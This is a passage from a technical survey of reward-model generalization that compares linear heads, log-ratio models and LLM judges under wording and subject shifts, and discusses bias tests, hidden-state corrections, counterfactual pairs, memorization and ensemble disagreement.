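| Test set | Chat-trained linear head | Chat-trained log-ratio | Chat-trained judge | Math-trained linear head | Math-trained log-ratio | Math-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
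| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |

Razin et al. conclude that log-ratio models do worse than linear heads when the wording changes, but comparably or better when the subject changes.

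The chat results are weaker evidence about wording than they appear. The linear heads led by 10.6 points on the original test responses and by 10.8 on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing barely widened the gap. Translation narrowed it to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Razin et al. argue that ordinary test responses resemble the training responses more in meaning than in wording, so the original test set is already a mild test of new wording.

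The evidence from the math-trained models is clearer. Both designs reached 97 percent on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's math pairs the linear heads scored 98.8 percent and the log-ratio models scored 51.5 percent. The log-ratio models scored 73.7 percent on the same pairs after chat training. Training on math seems to have taught the log-ratio models cues specific to the wording of the RewardMATH solutions.

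The log-ratio models' advantage on new subjects comes almost entirely from the two RewardBench sets. On RewardMATH, the chat-trained linear heads and log-ratio models scored the same, and both designs fell slightly below chance when trained on math and tested on chat. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a difference of two or three points could come from the choice of pairs. Razin et al. leave open why log-ratio models sometimes do better on a new subject.

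They ruled out two other explanations for the linear heads' advantage. One is that a log-ratio depends on hidden states throughout the response, which might be misleading before the response is complete. The other is that it subtracts a reference log-probability. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage remained when the linear head used the average of all the response's hidden states and when the log-ratio model used no reference. It also remained with other learning rates and values of β.

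### Verifying without generating

Other researchers had suggested that log-ratio models perform worse because they have to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognize them. A log-ratio model is also a language model, and raising the score of a correct answer raises the probability that the model writes it. If so, log-ratio models should be at a disadvantage wherever producing correct answers is harder than recognizing them.

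Razin et al. prove that a model can recognize correct answers without being able to produce them. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. Every correct answer now scores exactly δ higher than every wrong one, but the total probability of a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that total started at one in a billion and δ/β is 5, the model still produces a correct answer less than once in six million attempts.

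The proof shows what is possible, but training might still do something else. At β = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, a margin of 1 allows the probability to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is effectively no limit. Razin et al. therefore tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. A proposed cycle is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every graph that has one.

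In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices each. In every pair, the preferred response was a Hamiltonian cycle and the rejected one was an ordering of the vertices that did not form a cycle. On 200 new graphs, the log-ratio models chose the correct response 99.3 percent of the time and the linear heads 98.0 percent. When asked to write a cycle for each training and test graph, the log-ratio models never produced a correct one.

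This is strong evidence that a log-ratio model can verify responses it cannot generate. The result also fits the token-based explanation. Every response lists the same ten vertex numbers, so no test response contains an unfamiliar token, and the log-ratio models did not fall behind.

### Judges that answer in words

A judge that answers without reasoning is close to a linear head. If "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers, then

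P(Yes) = σ((U_Yes − U_No) · h)

where h is the hidden state after the response and the question. The judge is then a linear head with weights U_Yes − U_No, followed by a sigmoid. Without assuming that only two answers are likely, Razin et al. also find that a training step affects other responses mainly through their hidden states. In their experiments, the judge was about as accurate as the linear head on paraphrased and translated responses.

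A new linear head usually starts from random weights, however, while the judge starts from the base model's existing weights for "Yes" and "No". Reward models usually train for only a few passes through the data, so the starting weights can still affect the result, and the base model's standard for a correct answer can become part of the judge's implicit prior. This influence would fade in a linear model trained much longer on data it can fit perfectly, because its weights would approach the maximum-margin direction from any starting point.

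With more data, a judge that compares two responses can generalize better than a linear head. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both on the same preference pairs from Unified Feedback, using Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. The linear head was more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source (69.3 percent against 66.8), but the judge was more accurate on RewardBench (80.0 percent against 74.1). The pattern was the same with a smaller base model, Llama 3.2 3B.

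Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear head overfits because it maps each response directly to a score, while the judge's longer and more varied inputs make training harder and encourage generalization. The judge also sees both responses at once, so its advantage may come more from comparing them directly than from answering in text. The judge in Razin et al.'s experiments scored one response at a time and had far fewer training pairs. After chat training, it averaged 61.6 percent on new subjects, compared with 62.1 percent for the linear head. After math training, it averaged 56.3 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the linear head.

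The full GRAM method first trains the base model to write pairs of responses, without preference labels. This stage adds no evidence about what people prefer, so it changes only the implicit prior. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it raised accuracy on summaries from 56.5 to 71.6 percent. Accuracy still reached 67.4 percent when the unlabelled data contained nothing related to summarization.

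Training on one subject can also make a judge worse at another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge math. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.6 to 96.4 percent in math and from 86.8 to 91.6 percent in code, but fell from 71.9 to 68.9 percent in safety. This may be because checking code requires similar reasoning to checking math, while judging whether a request should be refused requires different criteria.

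### From better rankings to better policies

A judge that ranks responses well may still provide a poor reward for training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear head and a judge on the same data, with Llama 3.2 3B as the base model. The judge was significantly better at ranking pairs, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used its probability for the preferred label as the reward in reinforcement learning.

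A judge that reasons first often has a final probability close to 0 or 1, since its written argument has already settled the verdict. A slightly better response and a far better one then receive nearly the same reward. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which can differ from how much better people would find the response.

Wang and colleagues instead have the judge compare the policy's responses with one another and reward each response for the number of comparisons it wins. Compared with a reward based on probabilities, this raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8 to 41.3 percent. However, the judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A linear head cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each response a single score. Wang and colleagues resolve cycles by looking for the ranking that agrees with as many of the judge's repeated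 votes as possible.

Writing out reasoning can make a judge more accurate and still lead to worse policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to evaluate creative writing. At every size, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that gave only a verdict. But policies trained on the verdict-only judges' preferences reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings.

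When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a peak Elo rating of 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. These ratings come from a larger judge that Raychev and colleagues trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with held-out votes 79 percent of the time, but it also gave only verdicts, so it may share errors with the smaller verdict-only judges. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and a limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive overall. The experiment still gives developers good reason to test a judge by the policies it produces.

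### Generative value models

Some evidence for generative scoring concerns value models rather than reward models. A value model reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward the current policy will eventually receive if it continues, so the correct prediction depends on the policy's abilities as well as on the text.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict a fixed policy's success on math problems. Models that output a number in a single pass had similar errors at every size, and their errors varied sharply across ten random seeds. Models that reasoned before giving a score from 0 to 10 improved more reliably with size and generalized better to unfamiliar problems.

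Shan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass, and some value functions probably need more, however wide the network is. Writing out reasoning adds steps. The same limit could affect a linear head that has to check a long calculation. However, a finished response often shows its working, and a reward model does not have to predict how a policy will continue. The Hamiltonian-cycle test is one checking task that a linear head does well in one pass.

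### Matching the design to the expected shift

The evidence favours a linear head when the subject will stay the same but the wording will change, as when a reward model scores a new policy with a different style. A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" without reasoning is a sensible alternative, especially if the base model already recognizes good answers in the subject. Both depend on the base model's hidden states, so a developer can check beforehand whether paraphrases of the same answer produce similar hidden states.

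A log-ratio model needs no extra training if the developer already has a model trained with DPO. Its results on code make it worth testing when the subject will change, but the difference between the two math test sets shows that an advantage on one new data set may not carry over to another. Its score also depends directly on word probabilities, which gives the base model's word-level preferences another way to affect the score.

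The case for a judge that reasons is strongest in a new subject where a reader can work out whether an answer is correct. According to Liu and colleagues, generative reward models typically beat scalar ones with the same base model in some reasoning settings, particularly when choosing among several answers. Their accuracy also tends to track the base model's own ability in math and code. However, a judge uses more compute, since it may write hundreds of tokens for every comparison, while a linear head needs one pass over the response.

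Agent trajectories differ from chat in both wording and subject, and none of these comparisons included them. For a developer who wants to score agents with a model trained on chat, the safest course is to train a linear head and a judge on the same preference pairs, then test both on a few hundred labelled pairs of trajectories. If the score will be used to train a policy, a short training run with each would show whether the more accurate scorer also produces the better agent.

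## Testing and repairing a reward model on unfamiliar inputs

A developer can use a few hundred labelled pairs of trajectories to measure how often a chat-trained reward model picks the better one, but the results give little indication of why it fails on the rest. Trajectories differ from chat answers in subject, wording, format and length, so if accuracy falls from 75 percent on chat to 58 percent on trajectories, any of these differences could be the cause. If the new subject is responsible, the developer needs comparisons about tool use, whereas a failure caused by length may only need a correction to the finished model.

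### Changing one thing at a time

To separate the causes, the developer can start with held-out pairs that resemble the training data, then build several more test sets that each differ from those pairs in one respect.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording or language of the request | Both responses and the label |
| Response source | The model that writes the responses | The prompts |
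| Wording | Both responses, through paraphrase or translation | The prompt, the meaning and the label |
| Subject | The topic or kind of task | The models that write the responses, and their format |
| Misleading cue | Length, formatting or tone, so that the worse response has more of the usual cue | Which response is better |

For agents, a misleading-cue pair might contain a short successful trajectory and a failed one with many tool calls. Paraphrased pairs can keep their labels if someone checks a sample, but new responses and new subjects need new labels. In their survey, Liu and colleagues also list question difficulty among the shifts that lower accuracy, so a new-subject set should match the original in difficulty where possible.

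Testing a reward model on altered copies of the same pairs measures a change in accuracy more precisely than testing it on a fresh sample. If translating 1,000 pairs turns 80 of the model's rankings from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. With two independent samples of 1,000 pairs and accuracy near 70 percent, the standard error would be about 2 points, which is barely small enough to establish the same drop.

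Accuracy measures only how often the preferred response scores higher. The developer should also record the score margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's. If accuracy falls and the margins shrink towards zero, the model has stopped distinguishing between the responses. If accuracy falls while the margins stay large in magnitude, the model is making confident errors, which will strongly influence any policy trained on its scores.

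### Translated and scrambled summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind. The researchers tested an open reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model, on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data. They then repeated the test with the prompts, the responses or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The table shows averages across the three languages. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

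| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, about three times as much as translating the prompts. It also made the model more overconfident. Part of the drop may come from bad translations, which can spoil the better summary.

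In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they scrambled the responses lightly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they scrambled them heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on ordinary summaries. The original labels may no longer hold for heavily scrambled text, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the pattern suggests that a reward model is more likely to be confidently wrong about slightly unfamiliar responses than about gibberish. Results on the translated responses were similar to those on English responses with about 15 percent of their words disturbed.

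Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This is a concern because a summary is good only in relation to the post it summarizes. A model that ranks summaries almost as well without the post must rely largely on how the summaries read. A better test of whether a model uses the prompt keeps both responses the same and changes the request so that the other response becomes the right choice, for instance by asking for a detailed explanation instead of a one-line answer.

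LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from their two scores, r₁ and r₂, using an "energy score":

S = −ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The detector ranked a pair with translated responses as more unusual than an ordinary pair about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A theoretical reason to expect only modest results is that adding a constant C(x) to both responses' rewards lowers the detector's score S by C(x) but leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine S.

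### When style favours the worse answer

More recent benchmarks include pairs in which superficial cues are misleading. One of them, RM-Bench, has easy, normal and hard splits. On the hard split, cues such as formatting tend to favour the worse response. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open reward models score between 92.5 and 93.8 percent on the older RewardBench. On RM-Bench, they score 78 to 89 percent on the easy split and 47 to 55 percent on the hard one.

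If the pairs were otherwise alike, a model that ignored style would score about the same on both splits, so the gap between a model's two scores roughly measures how much it relies on style. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and it scored 91.3 percent on the easy split and 41.3 percent on the hard one. An average of the two scores would have hidden that the model did worse than guessing when style favored the wrong response.

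Familiar prompts can also inflate a benchmark score. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports that RewardBench 2's developers found a marked drop in accuracy after removing prompts similar to those in common training data. The three open models score only 73 to 76 percent on it. Part of this drop occurs because RewardBench 2 can include several wrong answers alongside the right one, which makes a guess less likely to succeed.

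### Counterfactual memorization

A benchmark cannot reveal which training pairs the model learned as examples of a general rule and which it learned one by one. Verhoeven and colleagues measured this by training 25 reward models on overlapping subsets of the same data, with each pair present in 20 subsets and absent from five. They defined a pair's counterfactual memorization as

CM = (average p when the pair is in the training data) − (average p when it is absent)

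where p is the probability that the model gives to the preference the annotator recorded. If the average is 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.4 without it, CM is 0.5. The 0.4 is the more useful number for studying inductive bias, because it shows what the learning procedure infers about the pair from all the other data.

The researchers used two data sets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people who talked to 21 language models, and Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs whose responses all come from one model. They kept all of each user's pairs in the same subset. A small network then predicted p from features of each pair, and a method called SHAP estimated how much each group of features changed the prediction. The table gives the average size of each group's effect, ignoring direction. The values are most useful for comparing features.

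| Feature | PRISM, in training | PRISM, absent | Community, in training | Community, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Model that wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Background of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

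A strong human preference made a pair much easier for the models to fit if the pair was in the training data, but helped far less if it was not. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory, since an ideal model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorize the close calls. However, part of the effect is built in for PRISM, because its training loss directly included preference strength, although the loss for Community Alignment did not. A pair that is easy for people may also be hard for a small network, in which case memorizing it is less surprising.

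The identity of the responding model had the largest effect on memorization in PRISM. No reward model saw the names, so they must have distinguished the 21 models by style. This usually helped, because people tended to prefer the same models. When someone preferred a response from a generally less popular model, accuracy fell moderately if the pair was in the training data and substantially if it was not. A new policy with a different style could therefore score high or low because its answers resemble those of a model that annotators liked or disliked.

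Length and compliance had a larger effect on pairs absent from training than on training pairs. The reward models applied a general preference for longer, more compliant answers to new pairs and memorized the exceptions. In PRISM, the most memorized pairs often had very short preferred responses, some only one word. The models also had to memorize pairs in which people preferred a refusal.

In the Community Alignment data set, the models did much worse on absent pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The models had apparently learned patterns that came from how the data set's creators collected the data.

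All these models were small, with 1 billion parameters, and were trained with low-rank adaptation. They trained for three passes through the data, although validation accuracy was best after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorization. A smaller replication with a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern. The features explained only 33 to 39 percent of the variation in memorization, and these associations do not prove that the models used the features.

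A developer can get much of the benefit with five training runs instead of 25. Each run leaves out a different fifth of the annotators, so every pair gets one prediction from a model that was not trained on it. The pairs that these models get wrong with high confidence are good candidates for the misleading-cue test set, once someone has removed the mislabeled ones.

### Biases in five strong reward models

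Careful data selection has not removed these shortcuts from recent models. Fein and colleagues tested the DeBERTa model that LeVine and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They took a set of grade-school math problems and, for each problem, paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred the correct answer. The last column gives the results after a correction described below.

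| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal length, and it scored the correct answer higher only when it was longer. The newer models' developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models now often score a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

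Hedging had an even larger effect for most models. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. On questions that a model ranked correctly without a suggestion from the user, adding a wrong suggestion made it prefer the wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether rewards rise when a response sounds like a particular language model. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable the response was under that model compared with the others. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the style of at least one language model. Although these measurements used fixed responses, they agree with the effect of model identity in PRISM.

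### Removing a direction from the hidden state

The proposed correction changes a finished model without retraining it. To correct for verbosity, Fein and colleagues take the average hidden state of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the hidden state of a new response, the corrected state is

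h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this removes everything along p. For a linear head with weights u, this is equivalent to replacing u with u − (u · p)p. The correction therefore restricts the head to functions that don't depend on p.

In the rescaled example of correctness and length, the weights were (0.1, 0.3). If p is exactly the length direction, (0, 1), the corrected weights are (0.1, 0), and the correct, shorter answer now scores higher. Suppose instead that the verbose examples were also more often correct, so that p is (0.6, 0.8). Then u · p = 0.3, and the corrected weights are (−0.08, 0.06), so the model now penalizes correctness. The examples that define p must therefore match in everything except the bias.

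As the table shows, the length correction brought the newer models' accuracy on verbose answers closer to their accuracy on concise ones. The method also worked for hedging, reducing the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, but it failed for agreement with users. On math questions, it made Skywork-Qwen-0.6B accept fewer wrong suggestions (42.2 percent, down from 59.6), but the model also accepted far fewer correct suggestions that would have fixed its own mistakes (24.7 percent, down from 69.1). The model apparently represents agreement with the user along the same direction as useful information about the answer.

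Some of the gains carried over to other inputs. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each new math problem and kept the highest-scoring one, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent and almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward. On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and colleagues don't consider a loss within 5 points meaningful, but roughly 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

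A correction built on a single subject may be wrong for others. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalized verbose math answers, so its correction favours length. On RewardBench 2, however, its rewards already rose with length, and the correction increased the correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44. Longer answers may deserve higher scores there, but a developer should check the direction of a bias in each subject before correcting it.

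### Adding counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair breaks the usual link between a cue and quality, for example by making the correct answer the shorter one. In the earlier two-weight example, adding such pairs to the ordinary ones left only one solution, so the implicit prior no longer determined which solution was learned.

The labels need the same care as the responses. Ordinary annotators in that example chose the correct, longer answer 73.1 percent of the time, which gave the condition w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Suppose the developer adds pairs in which the correct answer is shorter and labels them by program, so that 95 percent of the labels favour it. This adds the condition w₁ − 3w₂ = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The solution is w₁ = 1.97 and 3w₂ = −0.97, so the longer answer's extra length now lowers its reward by 0.97. The model penalizes length because the labels are cleaner for the pairs in which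 the correct answer is shorter. Such an imbalance could help explain why newer reward models penalize verbose answers, though Fein and colleagues did not test this.

A reward model can also learn to prefer whatever sounds like the stronger language model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on training reasoning models, describes countering this with counterfactual pairs in which the good response came from a weaker model and the bad one from a stronger model. To get convincing bad responses, the team gave the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Asking it directly for subtly wrong answers did not work.

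### Reweighting the pairs

DynaCF, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the original pairs and labels but gives less weight to those that seem to teach a shortcut. For each preferred response, simple rules produce versions with different formatting, verbosity or tone and nearly the same content. The method then compares the model's margin m on the original pair with its margin m′ on each altered one. The pair's sensitivity s is the average size of the change, plus a penalty for each version that reverses the ranking, and its weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is

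w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.5 in the only altered version, s is 0.7 and the pair keeps 30 percent of its weight. If the margin falls to −0.2 instead, the pair keeps the minimum of 10 percent.

Reweighting changes how much each training pair counts, but it adds no new evidence. If the correct answer is longer in every pair, multiplying the loss on all of them by 0.3 does not move its minimum. The method needs other pairs in which the better answer lacks the cue, such as greater length. It also measures changes in raw score units, so a model with larger scores will appear more sensitive.

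DynaCF raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard split from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for Qwen3-8B, compared with ordinary training on the same data. This took the smaller model from below chance to chance. Accuracy on the easy split barely changed. Gains on broader benchmarks depended on model size. On RewardBench 2, overall accuracy rose from 63.5 to 66.1 percent for the smaller model, but only from 67.9 to 68.0 percent for the larger one. Accuracy on the safety portion of that benchmark rose more, by 6.1 points for the smaller model and 2.9 points for the larger one.

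When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard split fell to 38.5 percent, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts, so its sensitivities are little help in predicting which pairs will lead it to learn them.

### Staying closer to the base model

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) adds a text-generation loss to the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter the hidden states in any way that separates the training pairs, even if this destroys distinctions that matter only for new inputs. The added loss keeps the hidden states useful for predicting words, which strengthens the base model's contribution to the implicit prior.

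The approach should help when the base model already represents the relevant differences well and the comparisons are few or narrow. It does not protect against a shortcut that the base model makes easy to learn. It may also preserve unwanted values, as the gap between base models in the Generalizable Reward Models series suggests.

Training first on a large, general collection of preferences also changes a reward model's starting point. In the NVIDIA experiments, a 72-billion-parameter model first trained on 15 million preference examples led early in subsequent training. With longer training, the same model without this preparation overtook it, scoring 95.2 percent on RewardBench against 94.1 percent.

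### Larger reward models

The NVIDIA team also observed that larger reward models, such as its 72-billion-parameter one, handled unfamiliar responses from the policy better. It trained models of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family on 82,000 preference pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with each increase in size, from 92.0 percent at 7 billion parameters to 95.2 percent at 72 billion. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that smaller reward models were more sensitive to style, and that the chat benchmark scores of policies trained with them fell more when adjusted for style.

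These measurements support the observation only indirectly, because RewardBench is a fixed set of responses and the chat benchmark evaluates the finished policy. A direct test would compare the accuracy of all four reward models on human-labeled pairs of unusual responses that the policy produces during training.

Other results suggest that size helps with some shortcuts more than others. The two Skywork models built on Qwen3 in Fein and colleagues' study have the same training pipeline but different sizes, 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The larger model followed users' wrong suggestions 24 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the smaller one. But making the correct answer verbose lowered the larger model's accuracy by 13.9 points and the smaller one's by 11.8. The base model also matters at a fixed size. In the NVIDIA tests, a reward model built on Qwen3-14B in its reasoning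 mode scored 46.4 percent on RewardBench, while one built on Qwen2.5-14B scored 93.2 percent.

Even with its largest reward model, the NVIDIA team avoided unfamiliar prompts because they often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team used only prompts from the reward model's own training data and left out math prompts, which had lowered a math benchmark score by 2 percent in early experiments. LeVine and colleagues found that new prompts did less harm than new responses. The two findings are compatible because LeVine and colleagues kept the responses fixed, whereas a policy that receives an unfamiliar prompt will also produce unfamiliar responses.

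Using a larger model has not removed the need for specific corrections either. For its next model, NVIDIA replaced the linear head with a 235-billion-parameter judge that reasons before scoring, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still describes a length adjustment and a bonus for good, concise answers.

### Shifts that nobody tested

A repaired reward model can pass every test and still fail once a policy trains on it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines how removing one bias from a reward model with correlated biases may lead optimization to exploit another. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a policy's responses as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

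Lamparth and colleagues prove that a repair that succeeds, one that replaces the bias with another, and one that overcorrects can all get the same score on the test distribution. This holds for accuracy and every other score computed on that distribution, even if the tester knows the true reward. As with the training pairs, two reward models can agree on every response in the test set and disagree on other responses that the policy may produce.

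After each repair, the developer should repeat all the tests, including those for biases that the repair did not target. The developer can then briefly train a policy on the repaired reward model and have people compare a sample of its new responses. These responses may reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for, but only if the policy trained long enough to find it.

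## Reading disagreement between reward models

Collecting human judgments of a policy's new responses is slow, so developers have looked for a warning sign that needs no new labels. One candidate is ensemble disagreement, the spread of scores that several separately trained reward models give the same response. Models trained on the same comparisons should give a response roughly the same score if the comparisons determine it, but their scores should differ if it depends on each model's initial weights instead.

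This works only if the models differ in whatever determines the predictions that the data leave open. In the rescaled example of correctness and length, full Bayesian inference gave the unfamiliar pair, in which the correct answer is shorter, a score difference of −0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.9. Suppose a developer instead trains many models from one base model that slightly favours length, with weights (0, 0.2), and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each starting weight. Training does not change the part of the noise perpendicular to (1, 3), so the models' predictions average −0.92 with a standard deviation of only 0.19. If people care only about correctness, the right difference is +1, about ten standard deviations away. The spread depends on how much noise the developer added, so it is a poor measure of how much the comparisons left open.

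### What to vary

The developer can build an ensemble with the least compute by freezing one base model and training several small output networks, or heads, on its hidden states. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the base model for each member takes more compute. Each copy gets a different random seed for the new output layer and the order of the data, and low-rank adapters reduce the storage the copies need. The developer can also train each member on a different random sample of the comparisons, a technique called bootstrapping.

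All these members inherit the same pretraining. To vary pretraining too, the developer needs several base models, pretrained from different seeds or taken from different families. Different families add the most variety, though some of that variety comes from inherited values, like those that separated the Llama-based and Gemma-based models.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant C(x) free for each prompt, which the developer must account for before combining the scores. Suppose three reward models score response A at 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, and response B at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. Adding 5 to both of the third model's scores would not change its training loss. The table shows the results of four common ways of combining the scores, before and after this shift.

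| Rule | A | B | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.93 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 2.67 |
| Median | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.74 | 0.90 | 1.38 | −0.31 |

The shift raises both means by the same amount, so B's mean is still slightly higher. It reverses the choice under the minimum and under the mean minus standard deviation, although the difference between A's and B's rewards is unchanged in every model. The choice under the median stays the same here, but other shifts can reverse it.

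One remedy is the small centering penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues added to the training loss. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes such centering as often overlooked but crucial, because stray constants can inflate the standard deviation between ensemble members. But the penalty acts only on training prompts. For a new prompt, the developer can subtract each model's score for one fixed reference response from its other scores. This removes the constant exactly, but any error in the reference score then affects all the model's other scores for that prompt. Models may also differ in the scale of their scores, so the developer should divide each model's centered scores by their standard deviation on held-out data.

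With the constants removed, the rules differ in which errors they are robust to. A single model that greatly overrates a response can raise the mean. The minimum prevents this if at least one member scores the response correctly, but it also lets one member's mistakenly low score sink a good response. The median ignores a minority of extreme scores in either direction, so in the example it ignores the only model that gave A a low score. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the score in proportion to the disagreement.

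### Early results

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to use disagreement to save annotators' time. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years. If disagreement identified the most informative pairs, annotators could label only those.

They built ensembles from small language models similar to DeepMind's Gopher. Each member had a new random output layer and its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons, and training updated the whole network. The ensemble then chose 4,096 of about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries to reveal labels for. Choosing the pairs its members disagreed on most did no better than choosing at random, and the same was true of two other selection rules.

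To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels sampled from a reward model they had trained on the full data set. This gave them the true preference probabilities, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for ensembles of three models and only 0.36 for ensembles of 42. Disagreement accounted for at most 13 percent of the variation in error. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, so good overall calibration does not guarantee that disagreement will rank individual errors well.

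Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them stayed close to one pretrained model, which Gleave and Irving called the foundation model "prior". This remained a conjecture because they studied only summarization and did not vary the pretraining.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got much more encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, where they used disagreement to make the reward more conservative. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true standard and used it to label responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the seed for the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

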